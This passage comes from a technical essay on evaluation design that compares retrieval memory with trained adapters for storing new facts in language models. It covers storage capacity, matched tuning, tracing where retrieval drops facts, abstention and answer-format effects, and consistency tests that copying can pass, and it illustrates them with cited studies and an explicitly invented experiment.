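An adapter's file size doesn't show how much it has learned. It takes 88 MB before training and 88 MB after, whether it holds 200 facts or none. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore proposes a load ratio as an estimate:

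load ratio = bits of information to retain / (bits per parameter × number of parameters)

Earlier research estimated that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, and Thinking Machines suggests roughly 1 bit per token as a typical upper bound on the information in training text. On these figures, the 192,000 tokens contain at most 192,000 bits, about 0.2% of the 88 million bits the adapter can hold. Invented names are harder to predict than ordinary text, so they may carry more information per token, but even ten times as much would fill only about 2% of the adapter.

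An adapter matching the 11 MB store in size would have rank 2 and, in theory, still have over 50 times the capacity it needs. But reaching that capacity takes long training, and a particular training recipe may use much less of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites a test with Qwen3-8B in which adapters of the same rank memorised 40% of the material with ordinary fine-tuning and 100% with another training method. The adapter's position in the model also matters. Thinking Machines found that 0.25 billion adapter parameters on the attention layers did worse than 0.24 billion on the MLP layers, the other main type of layer.

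Equal bytes therefore don't mean equal use of storage. A comparison is more informative if it reports the sizes of the smallest adapter and the smallest store that keep each route near its best score.

Tight storage limits can also change which method looks best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIITA*, limited the extra storage for continual learning to 1% of the size of the training data in bytes. On 15 language tasks with Qwen3-0.6B, their own method, which stores compact corrections to the model's internal state, scored 40.6, while FOREVER, which keeps old examples and trains on them again, scored 32.8. Their method remained strong at limits from 0.1% to 2%, but FOREVER did best with practically unlimited storage. This comparison left out adapters because adapters have a fixed size, so it doesn't show when an adapter would overtake a growing store. The models were small and the tasks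 didn't test new facts, but the change in ranking is a good reason to test more than one storage limit.

### Equal chances to tune

A researcher who knows one route better will often tune it better without meaning to. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is easy to set badly for adapters. Thinking Machines tried a range of rates for every condition and found that the best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for training all the weights. A researcher who copied the rate from a full training run would therefore be testing a badly tuned adapter. Retrieval has comparable settings, including chunk length, the number of passages, the embedding model and the wording of the prompt.

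The simplest remedy is to test the same number of configurations for each route, for example 20, drawn from ranges written down in advance. Every prompt wording the designer tries counts as a configuration. The ranges must also be sensible, because testing 20 learning rates that are all too low is no better than testing one.

The designer should choose the winning configurations on separate data, such as the extra facts used to find the plateau. Choosing on the 200 test facts would favor configurations that happened to do well on them by chance. The 1,000 pairs from those facts carry about as much information as 385 independent pairs, so a contradiction rate of 30% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If 20 configurations all had that true rate and independent errors, the best of them would look about 4 points better than it really is. The actual advantage would be smaller, because the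 configurations answer the same probes and their errors are correlated, but a route that tried only one configuration would get no such advantage. Ovadia and colleagues' best-of-five retrieval scores had this kind of advantage.

The unrelated-training arm should use the winning settings of the weight route without any tuning of its own, so that only the facts differ.

Training and retrieval use different amounts of compute even when both get the same number of tuning trials. Twenty full training runs take 9.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, as much as reading the passages for about 38,000 questions. A developer who tunes for a single set of facts should add this to the training compute, which would raise the break-even point from 2,050 questions to about 40,000 before counting retrieval's own tuning. A developer who reuses the recipe for later sets can divide the tuning compute among all of them. The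 designer should therefore report tuning compute separately and say how many sets of facts it covers.

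## Separating retrieval misses from inconsistent belief

Even when information, exposure and budget are matched, the retrieval route's contradiction rate alone doesn't distinguish a failed search from a model that uses a fact in one answer and ignores it in the next. Suppose the search for the question about the Orrin ferry's port finds the sentence about Calder, and the model answers "Calder". The search for the question about the tourist in Weyburn finds two notes about Weyburn's market instead, and the model guesses "yes". The answers contradict each other, but the model had the fact in its prompt only for the first question. If the sentence had been in both prompts, the model might have answered both questions correctly, or it might still have contradicted itself.

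### Five points of failure

A fact can be lost at several steps between the original text and the answer. Logging each step shows where it was lost. An intervention that restores the fact at that step, and changes nothing else, shows whether the answer would have been different.

| Where the fact drops out | Log entry | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the store | No entry states the fact | Search the original text instead |
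| Search | An entry states it, but the results don't include that entry | Put the entry in the prompt |
| Packing the prompt | The results include the entry, but the final prompt doesn't | Raise the length limit |
| Reading | The final prompt includes it, but the answer conflicts with it | Remove the other passages |
| Agreement between answers | Both prompts include it, but only one answer fits it | Give both questions identical passages |

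The last row needs both answers from a pair, because a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary reading error.

A retrieval memory can lose information while storing text, before anyone asks a question. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, logged each stage of the pipeline for 500 reading-comprehension questions. Splitting the source paragraphs into 80-token chunks and discarding the shortest fragments lost the answers to 23 of the questions, compared with only three for 140-token chunks.

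Memory systems that rewrite conversations into notes can lose more information. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced a sample of facts from conversations into the notes of several such systems. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of the facts intact, and Memory-R2 kept 72.6%. The researchers then replayed the test questions twice, first with only the original turns that held the evidence and then with only the notes made from those turns. Neither replay involved a search, so any drop in score from the first to the second came from how the notes were written. LightMem did almost as well with its notes as with the original turns, but far worse in normal use. It had stored most of the facts, but its search had trouble finding them.

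The designer has to log which entry the search found, not just whether the answer's words appeared. Muthyam counted a search as successful only if it returned a chunk of the right paragraph, because a short answer such as "South" occurs in many paragraphs. But Muthyam checked the final prompt only for the answer's words. In one run with deliberately corrupted search results, 60.8% of prompts contained those words, although the search had found the right paragraph for only 59.2% of questions. At least eight prompts therefore had the right words from the wrong source.

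The log should also keep the exact text that the model received. With 120-token chunks, retrieving five chunks instead of three raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 76.6% to 81.8%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. Muthyam suggests that the longer prompts overloaded FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model, or that truncation caused the drop. The prompt template put the question after the passages, and the software cut off inputs at 512 tokens, so some of the longest prompts may have lost the question.

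### The same passages for every wording

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of holding the evidence fixed to see how much inconsistency remains, in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*. They tested Atlas, a 330-million-parameter model that reads 20 retrieved Wikipedia passages, on about 22,000 facts. Each fact came in several wordings, such as "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in". They measured consistency as the share of wording pairs that got the same answer, averaged first within each type of fact.

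| Passages in the prompt | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Found separately for each wording | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Found for one wording, then given to all | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Found for a different subject, then given to all | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Random, the same for all | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Sharing the passages removed only 5 of the 26 points of inconsistency, so differences between searches don't explain most of the disagreement. The other 21 points remained even when the model read identical text. Identical text helped only when it was relevant, since irrelevant passages left the model about as inconsistent as no passages did.

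The 21 points probably overstate how often the model contradicted evidence it was given. Hagström and colleagues didn't check that the shared passages contained the answer, so in some cases retrieval may have missed it for every wording. Their lists of permitted answers contained overlapping places such as Glasgow and Scotland, so two compatible answers could count as a disagreement. Awkward wordings, such as "died at Edinburgh", also made every model they tested less consistent.

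*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) repeats the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of questions, using a language model to judge whether answers to paraphrases agree. On TriviaQA, agreement was 77.8% with a separate search for each paraphrase and 88.5% when the paraphrases shared the same passages. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, it rose from 48.2% to 69.7%. Sharing the passages removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement in each set, so the search accounted for more of it than in the Atlas experiment.

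The same work measures how much the passages retrieved for two paraphrases overlap, but this overlap is a poor guide to whether the answers agree. TriviaQA had one of the lowest overlaps, 32.5%, and the highest agreement between answers. Hagström and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only about 0.16 between overlap and consistency. Two searches can return different passages that state the same fact, so a designer should log whether each search found the needed fact, not whether it found the same passages as another search.

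Correlations can still suggest which component to examine more closely. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) measures how much a whole system's performance drops when questions are altered. It compares that drop with the drop in search performance and with the drop in answer quality when the documents stay the same. For typing errors in biomedical questions, the whole system's performance followed search performance more closely than it followed answer quality with unchanged documents. That is a reason to work on the search first, but it doesn't show which wrong answers a better search would fix.

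### Editing the evidence on a failed question

Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, directly tested repairs to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. The study took questions that a model had already answered wrongly and added the supporting paragraphs that the prompt lacked, deleted paragraphs that gave no support, or did both. Including the original, this gives up to four prompts per question.

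One question was where the creator of the programme *Call for Help* works. Qwen3-4B answered "LockerGnome" with the original passages and after the addition alone. It answered "TechTV" after the deletion alone, and gave the correct answer, "TWiT.tv", only after both changes. A designer who tried only one change at a time would have concluded that better evidence couldn't help.

Du drew 1,200 failures from about 11,000 by a rule fixed in advance, and 1,190 of them failed again when rerun. These are the numbers that each change repaired:

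| Original prompt | Failures | Addition | Deletion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked some support | 600 | 197 (33%) | 53 (9%) | 285 (48%) |
| Had all the support | 590 | Not applicable | 109 (18%) | Not applicable |

The 285 follows from Du's figure for how the two changes combine. Of all the failures, 64.6% persisted under every change. The share was 48% for prompts that had lacked support and 82% for those that already had all of it. Most failures in the second group therefore don't come from the search or from the distracting paragraphs that Du removed. The model may have been unable to combine the evidence, but some of these failures may be acceptable answers worded differently, because the scoring required a match with a listed answer.

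Du also made sham edits on a separate sample, as a control like the irrelevant-passages arm. The sham edits added or substituted irrelevant text, matching the real edits in length and position. Real additions repaired 22.3 percentage points more failures than the sham ones, and real deletions repaired 10.1 points more.

The logs of the original run were a poor substitute for these interventions. Du trained classifiers to predict which edits would work from the question, the full context and the wrong answer. The best classifier predicted the exact pattern of working edits for 63.7% of failures, slightly below the 64.6% achieved by always guessing the most common pattern. The classifiers did pick up some information about individual edits, and a better one might pick up more. But a designer who reads the logs and judges the causes should expect to get many of them wrong.

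The right repair also depends on the model. On a shared set of questions, adding support repaired 33.4% of the relevant failures for Qwen3-4B but only 10.2% for Mistral-7B. In the invented experiment, a diagnosis made with the untouched model may not hold after further training, so the designer should repeat the oracle run with each model.

Du's sample contains only failures, which suits a study of repairs but not a comparison of retrieval memory with continual training, because new evidence can also make a good answer worse. The designer should therefore supply the oracle evidence on all 1,000 pairs, including those that were already consistent.

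### Wrong answers with the right evidence

The highest published failure rates with oracle evidence come from small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models on questions they had failed without any passages. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, Qwen2.5-7B got only 14.6% exactly right, or about 21% under more lenient scoring. It generated text unrelated to the passage in 61% of its failures and declined to answer in 24%. With passages, the model also failed about 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

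These figures are probably too pessimistic. The oracle passage came from a small sample of Wikipedia and only had to contain the answer's words, whether or not it was about the question. For "What country is the Jutland Peninsula in?", any passage mentioning Denmark would qualify. Half the questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer often depends on two documents, and one passage can't supply both. Pandey also compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, which may have weakened it. The oracle evidence in the invented experiment is stricter because it covers every claim in the content audit.

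Newer models do much better with better evidence. He et al. tested models on LongMemEval-s, a test of memory for long conversations, giving them only the turns that contained the evidence. Qwen3.5-4B answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, Qwen3.6-27B 84.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.8%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes by the language model that scored the answers.

The share of failures caused by the search varies widely between tests. With an ordinary two-round search, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.4% on LongMemEval-s, and perfect evidence would have added only about 3 points. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests what a system has learned about a user's preferences, the same model scored 48.7% with the search and 72.9% with the right evidence. A designer who used only LongMemEval-s would therefore underestimate how much the search matters.

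Refusals are hard to classify as either retrieval misses or inconsistent belief. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, sorted a memory system's answers to 841 questions about single facts. The needed information was missing from the prompt in 3% of cases. The model answered wrongly from adequate context in 15% and declined to answer in 18%. These categories are uncertain because a language model assigned them and because the refusal category assumes that the evidence was in the prompt. Only 92 of the 154 refusals had at least 70% of the correct answer's words in the prompt. A refusal also doesn't show what the model would have said, so it can't contradict anything. For the diagnosis below, the designer therefore forbids abstention in every arm.

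### The 1,000 pairs, by search result

In the invented experiment, the log shows for each pair whether the search found the needed evidence for both probes, one or neither. All the figures are invented:

| Successful searches | Pairs | Contradiction rate | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 4% | 29 |
| One | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| Neither | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 14.3% | 143 |

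The two answers in a pair contradict each other more often when one search succeeds than when both fail. When both fail, the model guesses twice from the same background knowledge, and its guesses often agree. When one succeeds, the model bases one answer on the new fact and guesses the other. Improving the search could therefore raise both accuracy and the contradiction rate, if one search now succeeds in pairs where both used to fail.

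The 4% comes only from pairs where both searches worked, and this filter selects easy pairs, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the retrieval route's real inconsistency. The search succeeded on 1,640 of the 2,000 probes, or 82%. If the misses had been spread at random, both searches would have failed on about 32 pairs, but they failed on 80. Some facts are evidently harder to find than others, and a probe that mentions neither the ferry nor the port may also be harder to answer even when the model has the evidence in its context.

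The oracle run, which supplies the right passages for every probe, supports this. It produces 50 contradictions across all 1,000 pairs, a rate of 5%. If the 720 easy pairs still produce 29 of them, the other 280 produce 21, a rate of 7.5%. The filter drops those harder pairs from the retrieval route's score, while the weight route's 12% still includes them. Limiting both routes to the same 720 pairs would be fairer, but the result would describe only facts the search finds easily.

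Supplying the evidence in the oracle run removes 93 of the 143 contradictions, or 65%. Judging from the log alone, one would attribute 80% to failed searches, because 114 of the contradictions occur on pairs with at least one miss. The 65% is a net figure, since the new passages may have created a few contradictions as well as removing others.

An intervention like the one by Hagström and colleagues divides the search failures further. If the designer gives both probes the passages from both of a pair's searches, many of the 200 pairs with one successful search should become consistent. Pooling can't supply the missing evidence for the 80 pairs where both searches failed, unless the two sets of results happen to complement each other. The oracle run can repair both kinds of failure.

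The 1,000 pairs are statistically equivalent to about 385 independent ones. By the sample-size formula, with the average of the two rates as the base rate, distinguishing 14.3% with search from 5% with oracle evidence takes about 160 independent pairs, so the effect of the search is clear. Distinguishing oracle evidence from trained weights, 5% against 12%, takes about 250, so the sample is large enough for that too. But distinguishing search from trained weights, 14.3% against 12%, would take about 3,500 independent pairs, or about 1,800 facts with five pairs each. The experiment can therefore show that the model contradicts itself less when the facts are in the prompt than when they are in the weights, but not which complete system contradicts itself less.

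### Facts in the weights that don't come out

Continual training can also produce the equivalent of a search miss, in which the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, as O'Neill and colleagues' apparently forgotten facts suggested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from recall using only the model's behaviour, so the method also works on models whose weights are unavailable.

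They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote two kinds of test for each. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they show it the article up to the point where the answer appears and have it complete the sentence, or they ask a question in that same context. To test whether it knows the fact, they ask two direct and two reversed questions without the article. The model answers each question eight times, and it passes if more than half of the answers that the grader marks right or wrong are right:

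encoded: it passes at least one of the two tests in context

known: it passes all four questions without the context

Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know.

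The definitions account for some of this gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would count as having encoded 99% of the facts and as knowing 66% of them. But the failures Calderon and colleagues found were concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions, so they weren't random. In multiple-choice form, the models recognised the answers to reversed questions as well as they did for direct ones. The finding is therefore probably real, but the size of the gap isn't comparable with a search engine's miss rate. The facts also came from the models' original training, so facts that a developer adds later may behave differently.

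A designer can trace the weight route's failures in the same order as the retrieval route's. The content audit shows whether the training text stated the fact. Having the model complete the training sentence "The ferry to Orrin Island leaves only from the port of" tests whether training stored the fact. Asking the model to recite what it knows before answering tests whether it can use the fact to answer a question that doesn't ask for it.

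In the invented experiment, recitation lowers the weight route's contradiction rate from 12% to 8%. This drop is only suggestive, since confirming it would take about 900 independent pairs, or perhaps half that if the results are paired. The recited text also helps distinguish failures of recall from failures to use a recalled fact. If the model writes that the ferry leaves from Calder and then tells the tourist in Weyburn to board in town, it has recalled the fact but failed to use it. If it writes that the ferry leaves from Weyburn, the recall itself has failed.

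The instruction in the recitation test must not name anything that the question leaves out. "Recall where the Orrin ferry departs" would reveal which fact matters, much as oracle evidence does. Recitation also gives the model more tokens to work with before it answers. A control in which the model recites an unrelated fact of similar length shows how much of the gain comes from the extra tokens. For a fair comparison, the model in the retrieval arm should also quote the passage it relies on before answering.

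### When a search miss counts as inconsistency

The 14.3% measures either inconsistent belief or only bad access, depending on what we count as the believer. On one view, a search miss is not evidence about what the system believes. The store still contains the sentence that the ferry leaves from Calder, and the model uses that sentence properly when it sees it. An engineer could remove most of the contradictions by replacing the search engine, without changing any stored sentence or weight. It would be odd to say that a better index had changed the system's beliefs about hundreds of ferries and companies.

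On the opposing view, the working definition of belief applies to the whole system, including its store and search. A system that says "Calder" to one question and, in answer to another, sends the tourist to a quay in Weyburn has inconsistent dispositions, whatever the cause. The person asking can't see which component failed. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses the example of a bank's assistant that gives different instructions for closing a savings account and for shutting one down. The correct document in the store doesn't help a customer who follows the wrong instructions.

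The second view fits the working definition better, provided that only stable dispositions count as beliefs. An error caused by a network failure during a single question shows no more about the system's beliefs than a slip of the tongue does about a person's. Most search misses are repeatable, though, because the same wording sent to the same index will usually produce the same miss. Repeating the search on a sample of failed probes can separate these misses from one-off errors.

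Search misses are hard to excuse altogether, because a trained model can also fail to recall a fact that is intact in its weights. Excluding search misses from the retrieval score while counting recall failures against the trained model biases the comparison toward retrieval. Calderon and colleagues don't count a fact as known if the model can produce it for some questions but not others, and the same standard would count against a store whose search works only for some wordings.

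The designer should therefore report inconsistency at both levels. System-level inconsistency is the contradiction rate of the complete system as it normally runs, and component-level inconsistency is the rate that remains after an intervention has dealt with access to the fact:

| Route | System level | After the intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 14.3% | 5% | The experimenter supplies the evidence |
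| Weights | 12% | 8% | The model recites what it recalls |

The third column doesn't compare the routes fairly, because the oracle evidence is always correct and a recitation may not be. Letting the retrieving model write its own search queries and try again would match recitation more closely. Putting the text in the trained model's prompt would match oracle evidence most closely, but the model would then no longer be answering from its weights alone.

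The system-level and component-level rates inform different decisions. Someone choosing an assistant this month needs the system-level rate. So does a safety researcher who has planted a belief that must hold throughout a test, because a single miss could expose it. A developer deciding what to improve needs the component-level rate. Another retrieval system could have the same 14.3% contradiction rate but still contradict itself on 13% of pairs when given oracle evidence, so better search would barely help.

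## Matching instructions, answer formats and permission to abstain

The invented contradiction rates of 14.3% for retrieval and 12% for trained weights come from a test in which no system is allowed to decline to answer. Most systems in real use are allowed to decline, but a retrieval prompt often includes an instruction to say so when the search finds nothing relevant, while a trained model usually gets only the question. If the retrieval system then abstains more often, with replies such as "I don't know" or "that was never mentioned", that instruction may be the whole reason.

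Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often models abstain. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), models used a search tool on questions that the available documents couldn't answer. When the tool returned a bare refusal, Haiku and Qwen3-8B abstained on 79.5% of these questions on average. They abstained on 83.7% when the refusal came with an explanation, and on 92.5% when it was worded as a directive.

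The list of permitted answers also affects results. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the options for true/false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and models abstained 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, so much of this abstention probably didn't reflect doubt. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions. In the invented experiment, the answer to one probe about the Orrin ferry is a port, and the answer to the other is yes or no. An "unknown" option might mostly affect the yes/no probe and leave many pairs with only one probe answered.

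### Fifty invented users and a peanut allergy

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) measured how much of the difference between the two routes comes from such an instruction. It is a single-author preprint, and its main text and appendix sometimes disagree.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote life histories for 50 invented users. Deng trained a separate adapter for each user, with 20 passes over about a dozen questions and answers. The retrieval system searched the user's history and put the best five chunks in the prompt. Both systems used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each user had twelve test questions, six about facts in the history and six about plausible facts missing from it, such as whether the user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy. For the missing facts, the right answer was "no" or "never mentioned".

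The retrieval prompt told the model to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the chunks weren't relevant. The adapter's prompt at first had no such clause. Deng then added one, without retraining, and repeated the test. These are the shares of right answers, with both versions where the main text and the appendix differ:

| System | Facts present | Facts absent |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, no history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
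| Retrieval with the clause | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% or 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Adapter with the clause | 70.7% or 42.0% | 53.3% |

Adding the clause narrowed the adapter's gap behind retrieval on absent facts from 90.3 points to 45.7, so about half of the original gap came from the prompt.

The first row shows what the model could answer without any information about the users. It got 39 of 600 questions right (6.5%), so nearly all the answers depended on the histories. It also did about as badly on absent facts as the adapter did without the clause, so the model already tended to invent answers before training, and training didn't stop this. The adapters were trained only on answerable questions, and adding refusal examples to the training data might have changed the result.

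Deng attributes the remaining 45.7 points to where the memory is stored, but the two prompts still differed. The retrieval clause gave a condition the model could check by reading the chunks. The adapter's clause told the model to say no if it was "not sure" and not to fabricate a memory. Deng also didn't test retrieval without its clause, so we don't know how often the retrieving model would have declined without being told to.

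Retrieval scored 99.0% on absent facts but low on facts that were present. A system that always says "no, we have not discussed that" would get every absent fact right and every present one wrong, and retrieval's scores tend toward this pattern. Failed searches are probably not the cause, because the appendix lists each history as about 3,000 characters, or perhaps 750 tokens, and five chunks of 256 tokens could hold all of that. More likely, the model declined to answer or misread facts that were in its prompt.

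The average of the two columns is 67% for retrieval and either 62% or 48% for the adapter with the clause. Deng's combined score, a harmonic mean, is higher for the adapter than for retrieval in the main text (0.611 to 0.521) but lower in the appendix (0.470 to 0.521). The study is therefore good evidence that retrieval was better at recognising absent facts, but it doesn't establish which system was better overall.

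The result for absent facts also held on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where retrieval got 96.7% of them right and the adapter got 3.0%. With the clause in both prompts, the gap was 79.0 points, larger than on Qwen. Deng suggests that Llama's heavier instruction training makes it harder for an adapter to abstain, but the models also differ in size and original training data. The finding is more convincing because Deng had registered a test for the opposite outcome, in which retrieval would fail on absent facts and the adapter would abstain correctly.

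Deng tested style separately on 50 real short-story writers, measuring the probability each system assigned to the true endings of stories it hadn't seen. On Qwen, the adapter made each token about 1.6 times as probable as the model without history did, and retrieval made it about 1.06 times as probable. On Llama, the adapter was no better than retrieval. A single "personalisation" score for the Qwen systems would have averaged the adapter's large advantage in style with retrieval's large advantage on absent facts.

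### The same permission for both routes

For the storage question, the designer should use one sentence that fits both routes by mentioning neither passages nor memories, such as "If you have no information about this, answer 'unknown'." Running each route with and without this sentence separates its effect from the effect of the route. The untouched model, given no evidence, should also be run both ways. If the untouched model abstains on nearly everything when it has permission, and the trained model doesn't, training has made the model more willing to answer.

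For the system question, each route can keep the prompt wording that worked best for it on the extra facts. Published prompts can encourage either answering or abstaining. *Memanto* (2026), a paper on a retrieval memory system, adapts its prompts from a project that designed them partly to reduce refusals on ambiguous questions.

Any difference that remains after the designer matches the instructions may be a real property of the routes. *Route to Remember* suggests this is because a model with retrieved passages can see that they don't contain the answer, while a model answering from its weights has nothing to inspect. Matching the instructions shouldn't remove that advantage.

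To measure the advantage, the designer needs some questions that no text answers, such as the price of a ticket for the Orrin ferry, and should score them separately from the 1,000 pairs. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), 82.6% of the questions are answerable, so a model that never abstains is right 82.6% of the time about whether to answer. Unanswerable questions can also distort scores in the opposite direction. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) left them out of its main score because they gave a point for "no information available", so a memory could gain points by losing its contents.

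In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a system prompt that described when not to answer increased abstention without significantly reducing answers to answerable questions. But in Deng's appendix, the clause lowered the adapter's score on present facts by 14 points. A designer therefore has to measure how the instruction affects both unanswerable and answerable questions.

The grader also has to treat refusals from the two routes alike. In *Route to Remember*, the grader marked some of the trained model's valid abstentions as hallucinations, though it had accepted nearly identical replies from a text memory. These errors made up about a fifth of the hallucinations it recorded for the trained model on absent facts. The designer should hide the route from the grader and have a person reread a sample of the refusals.

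### Answers in the wrong format

Deng's last test used LaMP-3, a set of real product reviews. Adapters trained on a few of a user's past reviews and ratings had to predict the user's rating, from 1 to 5, for a new review. They got 63 of 200 right (31.5%), whereas always answering 5 would have scored 59.5%.

Of the 200 replies, 41 weren't a single digit. Some were in the form "4/5", and others continued the review in the user's style. Deng then restricted the output to the digits 1 to 5, without retraining, and reported that accuracy rose to 100%. Deng concluded that the adapters' memory was intact and that the apparent memory failure came from not following the instruction.

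The 100% probably measures how many replies were in a valid format. It can't be the accuracy of the ratings, because the restriction shouldn't change the 159 replies that were already single digits. Even if the other 41 all became correct, the total would be 104 of 200, or 52%. When Deng instead accepted any reply containing a digit from 1 to 5, 63 of 184 were right, or 34.2%, still far below the score for always answering 5. On a second set of 200 questions, the restriction raised the score from 41% to 60%, about the same as always answering 5. Format failures therefore explain part of the low scores, but the test provides little evidence that the adapters had learned the users' tastes.

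Other experiments suggest that enforcing a format doesn't make answers more accurate. Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the required format. In *The Format Tax* (2026), it raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy was 61.5% when the models could answer freely, so most of the loss came from asking for the format rather than enforcing it.

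The designer should give both routes the same format and score the replies twice, once strictly and once leniently. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the model wraps it in a code block that the prompt didn't ask for. That is reasonable when other software has to read the reply, but too strict for a test of belief. If lenient scoring reverses the ranking of the two routes, the strict score mostly measured format. The designer should also report how many replies even the lenient method can't parse, because each one removes a pair from the contradiction rate, just as an abstention does.

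### How abstention hides contradictions

A system that always declines never contradicts itself. If the contradiction rate is a share of all pairs, that system gets a perfect 0%. The designer therefore needs two numbers:

coverage = pairs with two answers / all pairs

contradiction rate = contradictions / pairs with two answers

A system that always declines now has zero coverage and an undefined contradiction rate, because the second formula divides by zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats the error rate of such a system as undefined for the same reason.

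Reporting both numbers still doesn't show which system is better if the systems' coverage differs. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of the questions, with 99% accuracy, and the second answers 80%, with 90% accuracy. The second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares error rates at matched coverage, withholding one system's less confident answers until both systems answer the same share of questions.

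Suppose that both routes in the invented experiment may now abstain. These invented figures are separate from the earlier ones:

| System | Pairs with two answers | Contradictions | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Trained weights | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| Trained weights, 700 most confident pairs | 700 | 49 | 7% |

Retrieval's lead shrinks from seven points to two when both routes answer 700 pairs. The other 200 pairs the trained model answered contain 59 of its 108 contradictions, a contradiction rate of nearly 30% for those pairs. Retrieval may have avoided a similar rate by declining its own hardest pairs.

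The remaining two-point difference could be due to chance. Distinguishing 5% from 7% takes about 2,250 independent pairs per arm, and all 1,000 pairs in the experiment are equivalent to only about 385 independent pairs. Distinguishing 5% from 12% takes only about 250 per arm, so a designer who ignored coverage could have reported a statistically significant advantage for retrieval.

The designer can rank each pair by the lower of its two answers' confidence scores, since one bad answer is enough for a contradiction. The plan should name the confidence score in advance, because the choice can affect the error rate. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B's error rate on science questions at 80% coverage was 36.9% when its answers were ranked by average log-likelihood and 27.1% when the model checked its own answers. Answer length can also distort the ranking. In *Route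 to Remember*, confidence per token had a correlation of 0.65 with answer length, and longer answers were more often right for some kinds of question and more often wrong for others. Short answers in a fixed format reduce this problem.

The designer can lower the trained model's coverage by withholding some of its answers, but needs a second prompt to raise retrieval's coverage. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses such a prompt to force answers to questions that a model first refused. Using it on retrieval's 300 incomplete pairs would show how many contradictions the abstentions had hidden. With a forced answer and a confidence score for every probe, the designer can plot each route's contradiction rate at every level of coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises such curves by their error rates at 80% and 90% coverage.

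The two routes can have equal coverage but answer different pairs, so the designer should also compare them on the pairs both answered, although these will mostly be the easier ones.

Pairs in which the system answers only one question need a separate count. If a system says that the ferry leaves from Calder but answers "I don't know" about the tourist in Weyburn, it hasn't contradicted itself, but it has failed to use the fact where it was needed. Neither its coverage nor its contradiction rate distinguishes this from declining both questions.

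## Consistency measures that copying cannot satisfy

Even when both methods answer every probe, a system's answers can agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with belief. The most common consistency test is to ask one question in several wordings and check whether the answers match. *Explain-Query-Test* (2025) gives a score of 1 if a model picks the same option letter for every wording and 0 if it never picks the same letter twice, so a model that always picks B scores 1.

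Some real models probably behave this way. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six sets of four-option questions. Four of the models matched one another's accuracy on every set to two decimal places, with scores between 0.22 and 0.27. Two others differed from them by 0.01 on a single set. The most likely explanation is that all six picked the same option number almost every time, which would give them nearly perfect scores on a paraphrase test.

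Stronger models can be consistently wrong in a less obvious way. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions altered in up to ten ways, with three variants of each. Of 2,014 wrong results, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Consistency was still informative, since by their counts about 6% of consistent results were wrong, compared with 34% of inconsistent ones.

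A retrieval system can also pass a paraphrase test by copying. If every wording of "Which port does the Orrin ferry leave from?" retrieves the sentence naming Calder, the model only has to repeat that word. Agreement between paraphrases then shows that the search is stable and the model can copy, but it is weak evidence of belief integration.

### Finding the probes that copying can answer

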